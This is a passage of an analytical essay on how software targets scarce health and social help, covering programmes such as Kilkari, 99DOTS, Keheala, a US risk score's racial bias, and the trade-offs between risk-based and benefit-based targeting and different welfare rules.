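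Kilkari sends one recorded message a week to about 3.2 million women at a time, roughly 16 times as many as mMitra. It also has a harsher version of SAHELI's eligibility filter. A woman who listens to less than a quarter of the content for six weeks in a row stops getting messages, because Kilkari can't use its capacity on phone numbers that may be wrong. More than half of the women who enrolled in Odisha in January 2022 were out of the programme within six months.

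*Improving Health Information Access in the World's Largest Maternal Mobile Health Program*, by Lalan, Verma and colleagues, describes CHAHAK, a system designed to keep more women in the Kilkari programme. Each week it would choose 1% of women for a home visit from a community health worker and another 1% for an automated reminder call. Its reward is the number of seconds a woman listens. Kilkari doesn't record education or income, so CHAHAK forecasts each woman's listening from her past listening. A model that used six weeks of history fitted the records up to 15% better than one that assumed, as SAHELI does, that only the latest week matters.

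CHAHAK ranks each woman by the number of weeks until her listening falls below a threshold if she gets help, divided by the number if she doesn't. This ranking can fail to maximise the weeks that women stay engaged, which Lalan and colleagues expect it to do. Suppose a visit would keep one woman listening for three weeks instead of one, and another for 20 weeks instead of ten. Their ratios are 3 and 2, so the first woman gets the visit and gains two weeks, although the second would have gained ten. The ratio favours women who are about to lose the service, which ARMMAN may prefer.

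In a simulation with 4,000 women over eight weeks, CHAHAK's choices added 49.6 hours of listening, compared with 31.5 hours for random choices. That is a little under five minutes of extra listening per visit or reminder.

The part of the work that reached the field was about when to call. Kilkari tries up to nine times to deliver each message, at random times of day, and still fails to reach about 23% of women. *Learning to Call* (Dasgupta, Maniyar and colleagues, 2025) tested a bandit algorithm that learns when each woman picks up. It chooses among seven two-hour slots, and its reward is an answered call. A few weeks of calls don't provide enough data to estimate each woman's pick-up rate in every slot, so the method assumes that women's habits follow a small number of common patterns and estimates her rates in untried slots from women who behave similarly.

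The trial took place in two districts of Odisha in January and February 2025. For the first three weeks, all the women were called at random times. The bandit then chose call times for 6,490 women, while 6,416 others stayed on random times. Over the next two weeks, women answered 46.3% of the bandit's calls and 44.8% of the random ones (p = 0.0006). The bandit group had already been answering a slightly larger share of calls, and adjusting for that reduces the gain from 1.5 percentage points to 1.0. The gain of "up to 12%" in the first section seems to be for the best of the seven time slots, in the late afternoon.

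The savings were much larger in simulation. In Lalan and colleagues' simulation, a simpler bandit cut the calls needed to reach a woman from 4.86 a week to about 2.5. In the field, the totals work out at 3.8 attempts per woman over two weeks with the bandit and 3.9 without it, a saving of 3%. The comparison is loose because the trial was short and used a different method, but it is a good reason to be cautious about other results from simulation alone.

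An answered call is also a less direct proxy for health than a week of listening, since someone who hangs up after two seconds has still answered. The bandit could raise the pick-up rate by moving calls to the hours when a woman's husband has the phone. Answered calls probably aren't equally valuable, either. In the trial by LeFevre and colleagues, Kilkari's effect on contraceptive use was largest among the poorest women and those from disadvantaged castes, but the bandit gives their answered calls the same weight as anyone else's.

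During the 2025 trial, Kilkari still normally timed its messages at random. Lalan and colleagues planned to test CHAHAK in one state before a national launch, but the published field trial covers only the timing of messages.

### A reported dose and a swallowed pill

Tuberculosis treatment usually takes six months of daily pills. Patients who stop early may relapse, infect other people or develop a drug-resistant strain. Many programmes used to make patients swallow every dose in front of a health worker, which meant frequent trips to a clinic.

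99DOTS replaces the trips with phone calls. Pushing a pill out of its packet reveals a phone number, the patient calls it for free, and the system records a dose for that day. Health workers see the records on a dashboard and follow up with people who stop calling. The system has reached more than 500,000 people in India and spread to seven other countries, according to *Impact of the 99DOTS digital adherence technology on tuberculosis treatment outcomes*.

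The call shows only that someone opened the packet. Thomas, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of the Accuracy of 99DOTS, a Novel Cellphone-based Strategy*, made unannounced visits to 597 patients and tested their urine for isoniazid, one of the drugs. They found that 88% had taken a recent dose but only 66% had phoned. At the error rates they measured, 1,000 patients would divide up roughly like this:

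| | Phoned | Didn't phone |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the pills | 616 | 264 |
| Not taking the pills | 47 | 73 |

A health worker who visited all 337 patients who hadn't phoned would find 264 of them taking their pills. The dashboard would show no problem for 47 of the 120 patients who had stopped.

Health workers can enter doses too, usually after phoning a patient to ask. Their entries make the records look better but make it harder to find the people who need help. With these entries included, 99DOTS missed about six in ten of the patients who weren't taking their pills, compared with four in ten without them. Patients may not want to admit to a health worker that they have stopped. *Implementation, feasibility, and acceptability of 99DOTS-based supervision of treatment for drug-susceptible TB* reports that median adherence in a Ugandan programme was 58.4% based on patients' own calls and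 99.4% with health workers' entries added.

In *Measuring Tuberculosis Medication Adherence*, Subbaraman, Thomas and colleagues (2021) studied the same group of patients and found that a cheaper check, asking them when they had last missed a dose, was about as accurate as the record of their calls.

### How past help distorts the data

*Learning to Prescribe Interventions for Tuberculosis Patients Using Digital Adherence Data* (Killian, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used 99DOTS records from nearly 17,000 patients in Mumbai to predict who would stop reporting doses. Home visits were the scarce resource, because one health worker could be responsible for more than 100 patients. Health workers rarely wrote down whom they had helped, which left a serious gap in the records.

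For example, suppose health workers visit 80% of patients who miss four doses in a week. Of those they visit, 80% start taking their pills again, compared with 20% of those they don't. The records would show that 68% of all patients who miss four doses start again, so a model would put their risk of continuing to miss doses at 32%. Patients who miss only two doses never get a visit, and 40% of them go on to miss more. The model therefore ranks this second group as the higher risk and sends the visits there. Its forecasts were accurate under the old pattern of visits, but moving the visits raises the first group's risk from 32% to 80%.

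Killian and colleagues worked around the missing records by using the dashboard's rule, which marks a patient as needing high attention after four missed doses in seven days. They assumed that health workers made home visits only to patients with that mark. They then trained the model on patients who didn't yet have the mark to predict who would get it within a week. Under their assumption, any home visit came after the mark, so it couldn't affect whether the patient got it.

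The model correctly flagged 248 patients in records held back from training, compared with 204 for a simple count of the previous week's missed doses, at the same rate of false alarms. It also flagged patients earlier, in time for a health worker to prevent up to 360 missed doses, compared with 204 for the simple count.

This solution only accounts for home visits. The effects of texts and phone calls remain in the data, so the forecasts hold only if the texts and calls continue as before. The solution also leaves out patients already marked as high-attention, because the health workers know about them.

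The model also cannot distinguish a missed call from a missed pill. Nearly 15% of patients with a known outcome phoned on fewer than a quarter of days but finished treatment successfully. A model trained on calls would lead to health worker visits for many of these patients. Checking whether health workers had entered doses for them by hand in the first week identified them almost as well as machine learning did. They also tended to attend particular clinics, so how a clinic used 99DOTS may have mattered more than the patients' own habits.

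The model wasn't in use in 2019, when the team hoped to test it with Mumbai's tuberculosis office.

### Choosing whom to call in Kenya

Keheala, a phone service in Kenya, asks tuberculosis patients to confirm every day that they have taken their pills. Anyone who doesn't confirm for 48 hours can get a call from a support sponsor, a local person with experience of tuberculosis treatment. *Policy Optimization for Personalized Interventions in Behavioral Health* (Baek, Boutilier and colleagues, 2023) analyses records from a trial that ran from 2018 to 2020. On an average day, 210 of the 608 enrolled patients qualified for a call, and the sponsors reached about 26 of them in effectively random order.

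Baek and colleagues used the records to estimate how many more days each patient would confirm over the rest of her treatment if she got a call today than if she didn't. Their method then picks the patients with the largest difference. This difference is similar to the gain from one call calculated for SAHELI in the second section, but the estimate uses 34 facts about each patient instead of two states and four probabilities.

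In the simulation, patients confirmed on 54.2% of days with no calls and on 62.0% with the sponsors' usual 26 calls a day. The new ranking reached 62.2% with only 12 calls. A ranking based only on the next day's results did worse overall, although its calls had a bigger immediate effect. It often selected people who were fairly likely to confirm the next day without a call.

Adding up confirmed days has the side effect of favouring people with many days of treatment left. The patients the new method chose had an average of 109 days left, compared with 68 under the old practice. Someone with two weeks left can add at most 14 confirmed days, even if those two weeks decide whether she completes the course.

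Keheala has stronger evidence of a health benefit than SAHELI does. In Keheala's first trial, treatment was unsuccessful for 13.1% of patients in the control group and 4.2% of those with Keheala's support (Yoeli and Rathauser, 2019). But that trial tested the whole service, including reminders, messages and calls. The improved ranking has been tested only in a simulation, which counts patients' confirmations that they took their pills. If a call persuades someone who already takes her pills to start confirming them, that counts as a success.

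### Fewer missed doses, same outcomes

A programme in China greatly improved the proxy but had no detectable effect on the outcome. In *Digital adherence technologies to improve tuberculosis treatment outcomes in China*, Liu, Thompson and colleagues (2023) followed 2,686 patients whose pillboxes recorded every opening. In half the areas, the box also gave a daily reminder and doctors reviewed the record each month. Patients who missed a fifth or more of their doses were to get extra visits, and those who missed more than half were to take their pills under supervision.

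Recorded missed doses were 11% with reminders and reviews and 27% without. But 16% of patients in each group died, left treatment, had treatment fail, needed drugs for resistant tuberculosis or had the disease return. The risk of these outcomes in the reminder group was 1.01 times that in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.73 to 1.40, so a moderate benefit or harm is still possible.

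Some patients may have opened the box without taking the pills, though an earlier study that compared box openings with urine tests found the openings fairly accurate. Patients in the control group may also have been taking enough pills already. Patients who were struggling got little extra help, as village and township doctors didn't visit them any more often.

Another likely reason is that a reminder can help a forgetful patient take more pills without keeping others in treatment. About 62% of the bad outcomes were patients leaving treatment altogether. According to Liu and colleagues, Keheala's benefit in its first Kenyan trial came entirely from keeping people in treatment. Missed doses can therefore fall substantially among patients who would have recovered anyway, while those in danger still leave.

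China's tuberculosis programme still planned to expand the pillboxes nationwide between 2021 and 2025, this time with live data. It based the decision partly on the improvement in recorded adherence.

### Vital-sign monitors in Uganda

The most dangerous time for a new mother is the first 24 hours after birth. Mbarara Regional Referral Hospital in Uganda, which handles about 9,000 deliveries a year, has piloted wireless monitors that alert a clinician's phone when a mother's vital signs leave the normal range. It won't have enough monitors for every mother. Boehmer, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Vital Sign Monitoring in Resource-Constrained Maternal Care*, designed software to decide who wears one and for how long.

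Every mother gets a monitor for a minimum period, such as the first two hours. Once staff remove a monitor, they can't easily return it to the same person. So the software only has to choose who gives up a monitor when a new mother arrives and none is free.

Its objective is much closer to health than answered calls or reported pills are. The planner incurs no penalty for a mother whose vital signs are normal, but the penalty grows exponentially as her vital signs move further out of range. One mother with very abnormal readings can therefore outweigh several with slightly abnormal ones. The objective also includes mothers who aren't wearing a monitor.

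That last feature would be hard to check, because the hospital would have continuous readings only for mothers who are wearing monitors. If a mother deteriorates after losing hers, the data might never show it. The sensors also can't pick up every complication, and a monitor helps only if a clinician responds. If an alert draws the only doctor away from another patient, the objective doesn't count any harm to that patient.

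Nobody had used the software to allocate monitors when Boehmer and colleagues published. Their main experiments used simulated patients based on intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, whose patients are very different from new mothers in Mbarara. In those experiments, the best results were up to four times as good as those of the best simple rule. The team also ran a first analysis on limited data from Mbarara, and listed more data collection, ethics reviews and field trials as steps before any real use.

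### Medical bills as a measure of sickness

Many US health systems offer extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments, to patients with complicated illnesses. Software finds candidates by giving each patient a risk score. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. The product predicted each patient's medical spending for the next year from insurance claims, and it didn't use race.

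The researchers compared the scores with the health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the programme. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8.

The software predicted costs reasonably well. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. The problem was that Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Some had more difficulty getting to a doctor, and doctors may also have treated Black patients differently.

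A simplified model shows how this affects who qualifies. Suppose a patient's spending is her number of illnesses $h$ multiplied by an average amount $k$ per illness, and that she qualifies when her spending reaches $T$. She then needs

$$h = \frac{T}{k}$$

illnesses to get in. If $k$ is 21% lower for one group, its members need about 26% more illnesses to qualify, which is roughly the difference the researchers found.

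Within each group, sicker patients cost more, so spending tracks illness well on average, and ranking patients by it is better than choosing them at random. Accuracy tests would not have revealed the failure, even if run separately for each group, because the software predicted spending well for both. The failure appears only when someone compares the groups on health, which is what the programme needed to measure.

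Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that if Black and White patients with the same score had been equally sick, the Black share of those who automatically qualified for a place would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then trained new models on the same hospital's records, changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total spending, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers also worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and spending. In a national dataset, this version reduced the excess illness among Black patients with the same score as white patients by 84%.

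The number of chronic conditions is a better proxy, but it includes only illnesses that a doctor has diagnosed, so people who rarely see a doctor will still look healthier than they are.

These figures are more than a decade old and describe an early version of the product. In 2024, the US health department issued a rule that gave hospitals and insurers until May 2025 to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in such tools.

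### Why leaving something out can do harm

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell developed a general theory of what happens when an objective is incomplete. In their model, a person values $L$ different things, and more of each is always better, but the software's objective includes only $J$ of them ($J < L$). Limited resources restrict how much of everything is possible, and the software changes the world in small steps that each raise its objective.

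For a simple example, take a health worker with ten hours a week. She spends $x$ hours persuading women to listen to messages and $y$ hours on their other problems, and the first hours of each do the most good. Suppose the total benefit is $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, but the software's objective counts only the hours on listening. She starts with three hours on each and four to spare:

| Hours on listening | Hours on other problems | Spare hours | Total benefit |
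|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.46 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 4.38 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 |

At first the software uses the spare hours, and the objective and the benefit both rise. After that, it can add hours to listening only by taking them from other problems. The objective keeps rising, but the benefit falls until it is lower than at the start. An even split of five hours each would have given a benefit of 4.47. Someone who checked the results after the first step would have concluded that the objective worked well.

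Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the stronger result that, under certain conditions, the person's welfare eventually falls without limit. The things the objective leaves out must be able to get worse indefinitely, the harm from losing them must outgrow the benefit from everything else, and the software must keep optimising for as long as it can find any gain. In the health worker's case the loss stops, because she can't spend fewer than zero hours on other problems.

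They also describe two ways to limit the damage. The software can leave alone anything its objective doesn't mention, or the person can update the objective regularly as the results come in.

None of the five programmes in the table at the start of this section meets all the conditions. Each system had a fixed, fairly small set of choices, such as 26 calls a day or a few monitors, so none could cause unlimited harm.

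Kilkari's timing bandit fits the theory worst. Calling one woman at a better hour takes almost nothing from anyone else, so optimising call times sacrifices little. CHAHAK's home visits fit better because community health workers have many other duties, and encouraging someone to listen takes time from them. The same applies to Keheala's sponsors, who had other work besides calling patients. Killian and colleagues' model only made forecasts, so it would fit only if a programme used it to assign visits. In Uganda, the clinicians' time is the shared resource, but any harm is hypothetical because the allocation was only simulated.

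The US software had a fixed number of places to fill, so choosing one patient meant leaving out another. But its objective included Black patients' illnesses at a lower rate, because less money went on treating them, rather than omitting their health in the way the theory requires. The harm also didn't build up as the software optimised further. The ranking was wrong from the first patient selected, so stopping early would have made no difference, though it would have helped the health worker in the example.

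## Should help go to those at greatest risk or to those who gain most?

The US hospital software might have picked the wrong patients even if it had measured sickness perfectly, because the sickest patients aren't always the ones whom extra care helps most. A programme therefore has to decide whether its software should estimate how sick patients are or how much extra care would help them.

Statisticians describe this choice with two possible outcomes for each person. $Y(0)$ is what happens if nobody helps her, and $Y(1)$ is what happens if someone does. Her risk is how bad $Y(0)$ is likely to be. Her benefit is the improvement that help should bring,

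$$E[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X\,],$$

where $X$ is whatever the programme knows about her. Risk-based targeting gives help to the people with the highest risk, and benefit-based targeting gives it to the people with the largest benefit.

Here are four invented tuberculosis patients who might abandon their treatment:

| | Abandons treatment, no home visit (risk) | Abandons treatment, home visit | Benefit (percentage points) | Rank by risk | Rank by benefit |
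|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esha | 90% | 85% | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Farida | 60% | 35% | 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Gauri | 40% | 25% | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Hema | 10% | 8% | 2 | 4 | 4 |

A health worker with time for two visits would go to Esha and Farida if she ranked by risk, and would prevent 0.30 abandoned treatments on average. If she ranked by benefit, she would go to Farida and Gauri and prevent 0.40. With time for only one visit, she would go to Esha if she ranked by risk and prevent 0.05, while choosing at random would prevent about 0.12.

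Risk still limits benefit. A visit can't lower Hema's chance of abandoning treatment by more than ten percentage points, because that chance is only 10% without one. People at high risk have more room to improve, though they don't always improve.

### What "need" meant in SAHELI

The Whittle index measures benefit, defined as extra listening rather than better health, but people who worked with the system often described it in terms of need. One health worker, quoted earlier, said the calls now went to those "who need this call the most". Verma and colleagues begin their 2026 summary with the problem of reaching people "most in need", but later say that the software predicts who "would benefit most" from a call. Mate and colleagues also described the 2021 pilot in terms of benefit.

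These descriptions can all be right, because "need" has two meanings. A woman can be in need because she is badly off, or she can need a call because nothing else will bring her back. Woman A in the first section had both kinds of need, and woman C had only the first kind. To help women like C, ARMMAN would have had to offer something other than a call.

### When the two rankings agree

If help reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion, ranking people by risk gives the same order as ranking them by how much they gain. A drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a fifth lowers a 30% risk by six percentage points and a 5% risk by one.

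*Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (2021) describes how doctors commonly choose patients for blood-pressure drugs by their risk of heart disease, on the hypothesis that high-risk patients gain most. A large trial called SPRINT found that aiming for a systolic pressure below 120 prevented more major heart problems and strokes than aiming for below 140. But that was an average result among older adults already at elevated risk, so it doesn't show that benefit rises with risk.

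*Individualized treatment effect was predicted best by modeling baseline risk in interaction* (2022) provides better support. It cites a re-analysis of 32 large medical trials showing that the absolute benefit of treatment differed substantially between low-risk and high-risk patients.

Risk can also be enough to decide who gets help when the help works for nearly everyone. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Los Angeles project that predicts who will become homeless and offers them a sizeable sum of money. If the money almost always keeps people housed, those most likely to lose their homes without it also gain the most.

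In 2017, the City University of New York and the nonprofit ideas42 sent a random half of 25,167 community college students texts and emails urging them to renew their financial aid. About 43% of those students filed by the deadline, compared with 37% of the others. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) used the results to estimate what would have happened if the colleges had used other ways to choose which half to remind.

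Reminding the half of students least likely to file would have raised on-time filing from 36.5% to about 38.5%, less than a third of the gain from reminding everyone. Reminding a random half would have achieved half of the full gain. Reminding the students with the highest estimated benefit would have raised on-time filing to 41.2% and achieved 68% of the full gain.

A text message probably does little for a student who has all but left college. It works best on someone who was already close to filing. Athey and colleagues captured this with a formula in which a reminder gives every student the same push:

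$$P(\text{files}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + \beta t)}}$$

Here $a$ is the student's own inclination to file, $t$ is 1 if she gets a reminder and 0 if she doesn't, and $\beta$ is how much a reminder raises that inclination. If $\beta$ is 0.3, a reminder raises the chance of filing by 1.6 percentage points for a student who starts at 5%, 7.4 points for one who starts at 50% and 1.2 points for one who starts at 95%.

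For their best ranking, the researchers predicted each student's chance of filing without a reminder, which is a risk score, and used this formula to calculate how much a reminder would help her. This ranking captured about 75% of the full gain with half the reminders. The risk score was very useful, but it took a trial to show that the colleges shouldn't start with the students at highest risk.

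In other programmes, risk may be unrelated to how much people gain from help. US states predict which unemployed people will stay on benefits longest and require them to use job services. Liu and colleagues discuss a 2003 study by Black and colleagues of one such system, which scored people from 1 to 20. It predicted the length of unemployment better than earlier models in other states, but its predictions were generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

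Cash grants in Kenya are a harder case, because many people would want the money to go to the poorest. The charity GiveDirectly gave eligible rural households about $1,000 each. Researchers used surveys of almost 5,000 households in 653 villages, according to a project description, *Targeting impact versus deprivation*. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) conclude that choosing households by poverty alone is unattractive unless the planner has an extreme preference for redistribution. In an earlier version (2022), they warn that a planner who used simpler prediction models could reach a different conclusion.

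### Five trials compared

In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2025) compared the two approaches across five randomised trials, ranging from job training to acupuncture. They trained models to predict each person's risk and benefit, then tested the resulting rankings on people whose data the models hadn't used.

With realistic predictions, benefit-based targeting was significantly better only in the largest trial, which studied class sizes in Tennessee. It seemed to do better in the job-training trial too, but the difference could have been due to chance. The other three trials showed no clear difference. Risk-based targeting tended to beat choosing people at random, though not significantly in any trial.

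The researchers then simulated much more accurate estimates of benefit by letting the ranking use each person's actual outcome, which no programme could know in advance. Benefit-based targeting now performed best in all five trials.

This result is better read as an upper limit on what improved data could achieve. Sharma and Wilder scored the rankings with estimates based on the same outcomes, so the benefit ranking was almost certain to score best. These estimates also count luck as benefit, since a trainee who found a good job for an unrelated reason looks like someone the training helped.

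Most programmes have no trial to learn from. They have records of cases where staff chose whom to help, and the people who got help may have differed from the rest in ways that also affected their outcomes, a problem called confounding. Sharma and Wilder simulated confounding by deleting the records of some people who got help and seemed to gain most from it, and of some who got no help and seemed to have least to gain. With the more accurate estimates, targeting by benefit usually still produced a larger total gain than targeting by risk, even after heavy deletion.

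To model a policymaker who cared more about people at high risk, they also raised the weight on those people's gains until risk-based targeting did better. The table shows their results converted into a ratio, which is how many times as much a gain would have to count for someone at the 75th percentile of risk as for someone at the 25th.

| Trial | People | Accurate estimates, 10% deleted | Accurate estimates, 40% deleted | Realistic estimates, 10% deleted | Realistic estimates, 40% deleted |
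|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to very poor households in India | 796 | 70 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Job training | 722 | 26 | 1.6 | 100+ | 100+ |
| Licorice gargle for sore throats after surgery | 236 | 55 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Acupuncture for chronic headaches | 401 | 43 | 18 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Small kindergarten classes in Tennessee | 3,712 | 100+ | 100+ | 4.5 | 2 |

A ratio of 1 means that risk-based targeting did at least as well as targeting those who gain most, even with no extra weight on high-risk people. With accurate estimates and little confounding, a policymaker would prefer risk-based targeting only if she favoured high-risk people very strongly. With realistic estimates, she might prefer it without favouring them at all.

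The ratios are also unstable. In the job-training trial with realistic estimates, the ratio is above 100 with 20% of the data deleted, falls to 1 at 25%, and is back above 100 at 35%. Sharma and Wilder conclude that the main obstacle to benefit-based targeting is the lack of data good enough to predict who benefits, and that confounding and concern for the worst-off matter less. Their evidence about data is convincing, but their claim that confounding and concern for the worst-off matter less depends largely on the simulated estimates.

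### The case for using risk

A programme can usually estimate risk from its existing records, because they include what happened to people who got no help. To estimate benefit, it also needs data on what happened to similar people who did get help, and there may be very few such people.

Suppose a programme has records for 500 similar women, of whom 20 got a call, and about half the women listen in a given week. The standard error is about 2 percentage points for the share who listen without a call, but about 11 points for the difference a call makes. The programme could not distinguish a real benefit of ten points from zero. SAHELI's builders had the same problem with their sparse records of service calls.

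Large trials don't entirely solve the problem of estimating who gains most. In a trial with more than 25,000 students, Athey and colleagues found that their most flexible model exaggerated how much the benefit varied. In the 2017 data, the real differences were only about 63% to 79% as large as predicted. *Individualized treatment effect was predicted best by modeling baseline risk in interaction* also reports that models which estimate benefit directly often got its size wrong in simulations. Models based on risk estimated the size more accurately, but were worse at identifying who would benefit more when other characteristics also affected the benefit.

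Many people also think, on moral grounds, that a public service owes most to those who are worst off, even if someone else would gain a little more. Sharma and Wilder acknowledge that their comparison leaves this view out, because it judges a policy only by its outcomes.

Ranking by benefit can also put groups who already face disadvantages further behind. Liu and colleagues looked at supervised release in Cook County, Illinois, where the county recommended supervision for defendants with high risk scores. They estimated that supervision reduced missed court dates more, on average, for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black or white Hispanic defendants. In a programme that offered useful support, ranking by benefit could therefore shift places towards white defendants. (In Cook County supervision meant electronic monitoring, so fewer places might be welcome.)

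One weakness of the statistical argument is that a programme that ranks by risk still relies on an untested belief about who benefits. Risk can also be hard to measure. Many US cities used an hour-long interview called the VI-SPDAT to find the homeless people in greatest need, but evaluations found that it could miss how vulnerable some people were, and its developer announced that cities should phase it out.

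The moral argument is stronger, but it doesn't always favour the person at highest risk. A programme can give extra weight to gains for people who are badly off, as the next section discusses, but Farida should still get the only visit unless a gain for Esha counts more than five times as much as an equal gain for Farida. A visit also does little to meet a duty to Esha if it leaves her with an 85% chance of abandoning treatment. She probably needs a different kind of help, and a programme that stops visiting people like her may never find out what would work.

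### Learning by partial lottery

A randomised trial would show how much help achieves, but staff may reasonably object to giving high-risk and low-risk people the same chance of receiving it. In *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, Wilder and Welle (2025) propose a compromise in which everyone has some chance of help and people at higher risk have a better one. For example, someone at very high risk might have a 90% chance of a place and someone at low risk a 5% chance, with a random draw deciding each case.

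Because the programme knows each person's chance $p$, it can correct for the unequal odds afterwards. It gives each helped person's outcome a weight of $1/p$ and each unhelped person's outcome a weight of $1/(1-p)$, so that both groups represent everyone who was eligible. The software sets the chances to make

$$E\left[\frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{1-p}\right]$$

as small as possible, while respecting the limit on places and guaranteeing a chosen level of service to people at high risk. A smaller value means a more precise estimate of the effect of help.

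The expression inside the brackets is 4 for a person with a 50% chance of getting a place, about 11 for a 90% chance and 101 for a 99% chance. So giving someone priority reduces precision fairly little, but guaranteeing her a place reduces it a lot.

Wilder and Welle tested the method on Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, records of 9,213 people who had been eligible for housing assistance and 76,052 people released from jail. They simulated the effect of help as a 10% cut in each person's risk, so the test is about sample sizes and doesn't show whether any real programme works.

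The measure of service was the share of people heading for a bad outcome who would be offered help. The partial lottery could keep 90% of the best possible score but would need about 1.5 to 3 times as many people as an ordinary trial.

The 90% figure may understate the loss to people in need. Suppose 1,000 people are heading for a bad outcome and there are places for 30% of everyone eligible. A lottery would reach 300 of the 1,000. If strict risk-based targeting would reach 400, keeping 90% of that means reaching 360. The programme would lose 40 of the 100 extra people targeting would have reached.

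The design is also suited mainly to measuring the average effect of help. Finding out who benefits more takes longer because each subgroup contains fewer people. Evidence about people at the extremes of risk builds up to 1.5 times more slowly than evidence about the average. A programme run mainly to learn about its highest-risk people can adjust people's chances of receiving help, but it will then learn less about everyone else.

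Whenever SAHELI had to choose among women with the same index, it picked at random, which created a small, unintended lottery. ARMMAN could compare the women picked with those passed over to see what a call achieved for that group. The comparison wouldn't cover groups that never came near the top of the list.

### More places or better predictions?

Better predictions aren't the only way to do more good. A programme could also hire another health worker. Perdomo (2024), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares these options in a model where people's benefits follow a bell curve and the programme helps those with the highest predicted benefit. The average gain across everyone eligible is

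$$V = \alpha\mu + \gamma\sigma\,\phi(z).$$

The programme can help a share $\alpha$ of people. Benefits have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the predictions explain a share $\gamma^2$ of their variance. A lottery would achieve an average benefit of $\alpha\mu$ across the whole population. If predicted benefits follow a bell curve, helping the people with the highest predictions adds $\gamma\sigma\phi(z)$, where $\phi(z)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off for getting help.

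For example, take 10,000 people for whom help raises the chance of a good outcome by an average of 5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 10:

| | Places | Share of variation explained | Extra good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At present | 200 | 9% | 24.5 |
| Better predictions | 200 | 18% | 30.5 |
| More places | 300 | 9% | 35.4 |
| Perfect predictions | 200 | 100% | 58.4 |

Adding 100 places does more good than doubling the share of variation that the predictions explain. Perfect predictions would do even more good, but nobody can make them, and about 530 places with the present predictions would do as much good as perfect predictions.

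Perdomo shows that, for small changes, expanding access by one percentage point is worth roughly $\gamma/\alpha$ times as much as raising $\gamma$ by one point. In the example, $\gamma$ is 0.3 and $\alpha$ is 0.02, so the ratio is 15. Adding places would therefore make sense unless expanding access by one point cost more than about 15 times as much as improving prediction by one point. The ratio is higher when the average benefit is large, and higher still in a version of the model where each person either benefits or doesn't.

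The argument holds only if most people gain from the help, so it doesn't apply to something like an invasive test that can lead to a harmful misdiagnosis. The planner must also know what extra places and better data would cost, and be able to estimate benefit directly, which the trials above show is difficult. Perdomo's main proof covers only programmes with places for fewer than 5% of people.

The 2021 SAHELI pilot had enough calls for about 20% of the women in each called group. With the same $\gamma$ of 0.3, the rule of thumb would give a ratio of only 1.5, so extra calls would have a much smaller advantage over better predictions.

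The 2022 trial of the two training methods suggests that a better ranking helped more than extra calls would have. With the same 1,800 calls, decision-focused learning prevented about three times as many engagement drops as two-stage learning. At its average rate per call, the two-stage method would have needed about 5,600 calls to prevent as many, in a group of only 3,000 women. Some of that gap may have been luck, but ARMMAN could hardly have closed it by hiring more callers.

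## How should gains to different people be weighed against each other?

Even when a programme knows how much each person would gain from help, it may still have to decide whether equal gains should count equally. In the previous section's tuberculosis example, a home visit would raise Farida's chance of finishing treatment from 40% to 65%, and Esha's from 10% to 15%. Farida would gain five times as much, but Esha is much worse off.

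In economics, a social welfare function is a rule for combining different people's outcomes into one score. SAHELI, like other standard restless bandits, used the simplest one, which adds up everyone's points. Under that rule, Farida gets the visit. The total is the same whether ten women each listen for one week or one woman listens for ten weeks.

There is a good case for adding the gains together. Adding spares the programme from deciding whose outcome matters more. It is also the rule the four patients would choose if each cared only about her own treatment and didn't know which patient she would turn out to be. Her chance of finishing would be 50% with no visits, 51.25% if the only visit went to Esha and 56.25% if it went to Farida. This argument may not persuade Esha, who does know which patient she is. Adding also lets the planner work out each Whittle index separately.

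### Maximin and Nash welfare

*Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023) adapts restless bandits to two other rules for groups of people. Maximin makes the worst-off group's outcome as good as possible. Nash welfare maximizes the product of the groups' outcomes.

Their example has two groups and two units of budget. A group that receives $b$ units ends up with an outcome of $2b+1$ if it is group 1 and $4(b+1)$ if it is group 2:

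| Units to groups 1 and 2 | Outcomes | Sum | Lowest outcome | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 1 and 12 | 13 | 1 | 12 |
| 1 and 1 | 3 and 8 | 11 | 3 | 24 |
| 2 and 0 | 5 and 4 | 9 | 4 | 20 |

A planner who maximised the sum would give both units to group 2, where they do the most good. Under maximin both would go to group 1, and under Nash welfare each group would get one.

Nash welfare falls in between because it multiplies people's outcomes together, which makes proportional gains matter. Going from 1 to 3 counts as much as going from 4 to 12. A visit multiplies Farida's chance of finishing treatment by 1.625 and Esha's by 1.5, so if there were only one visit, Farida would still get it. A second visit would go to Esha rather than Gauri, whose chance it would multiply by only 1.25. Under maximin, Esha would get the first visit.

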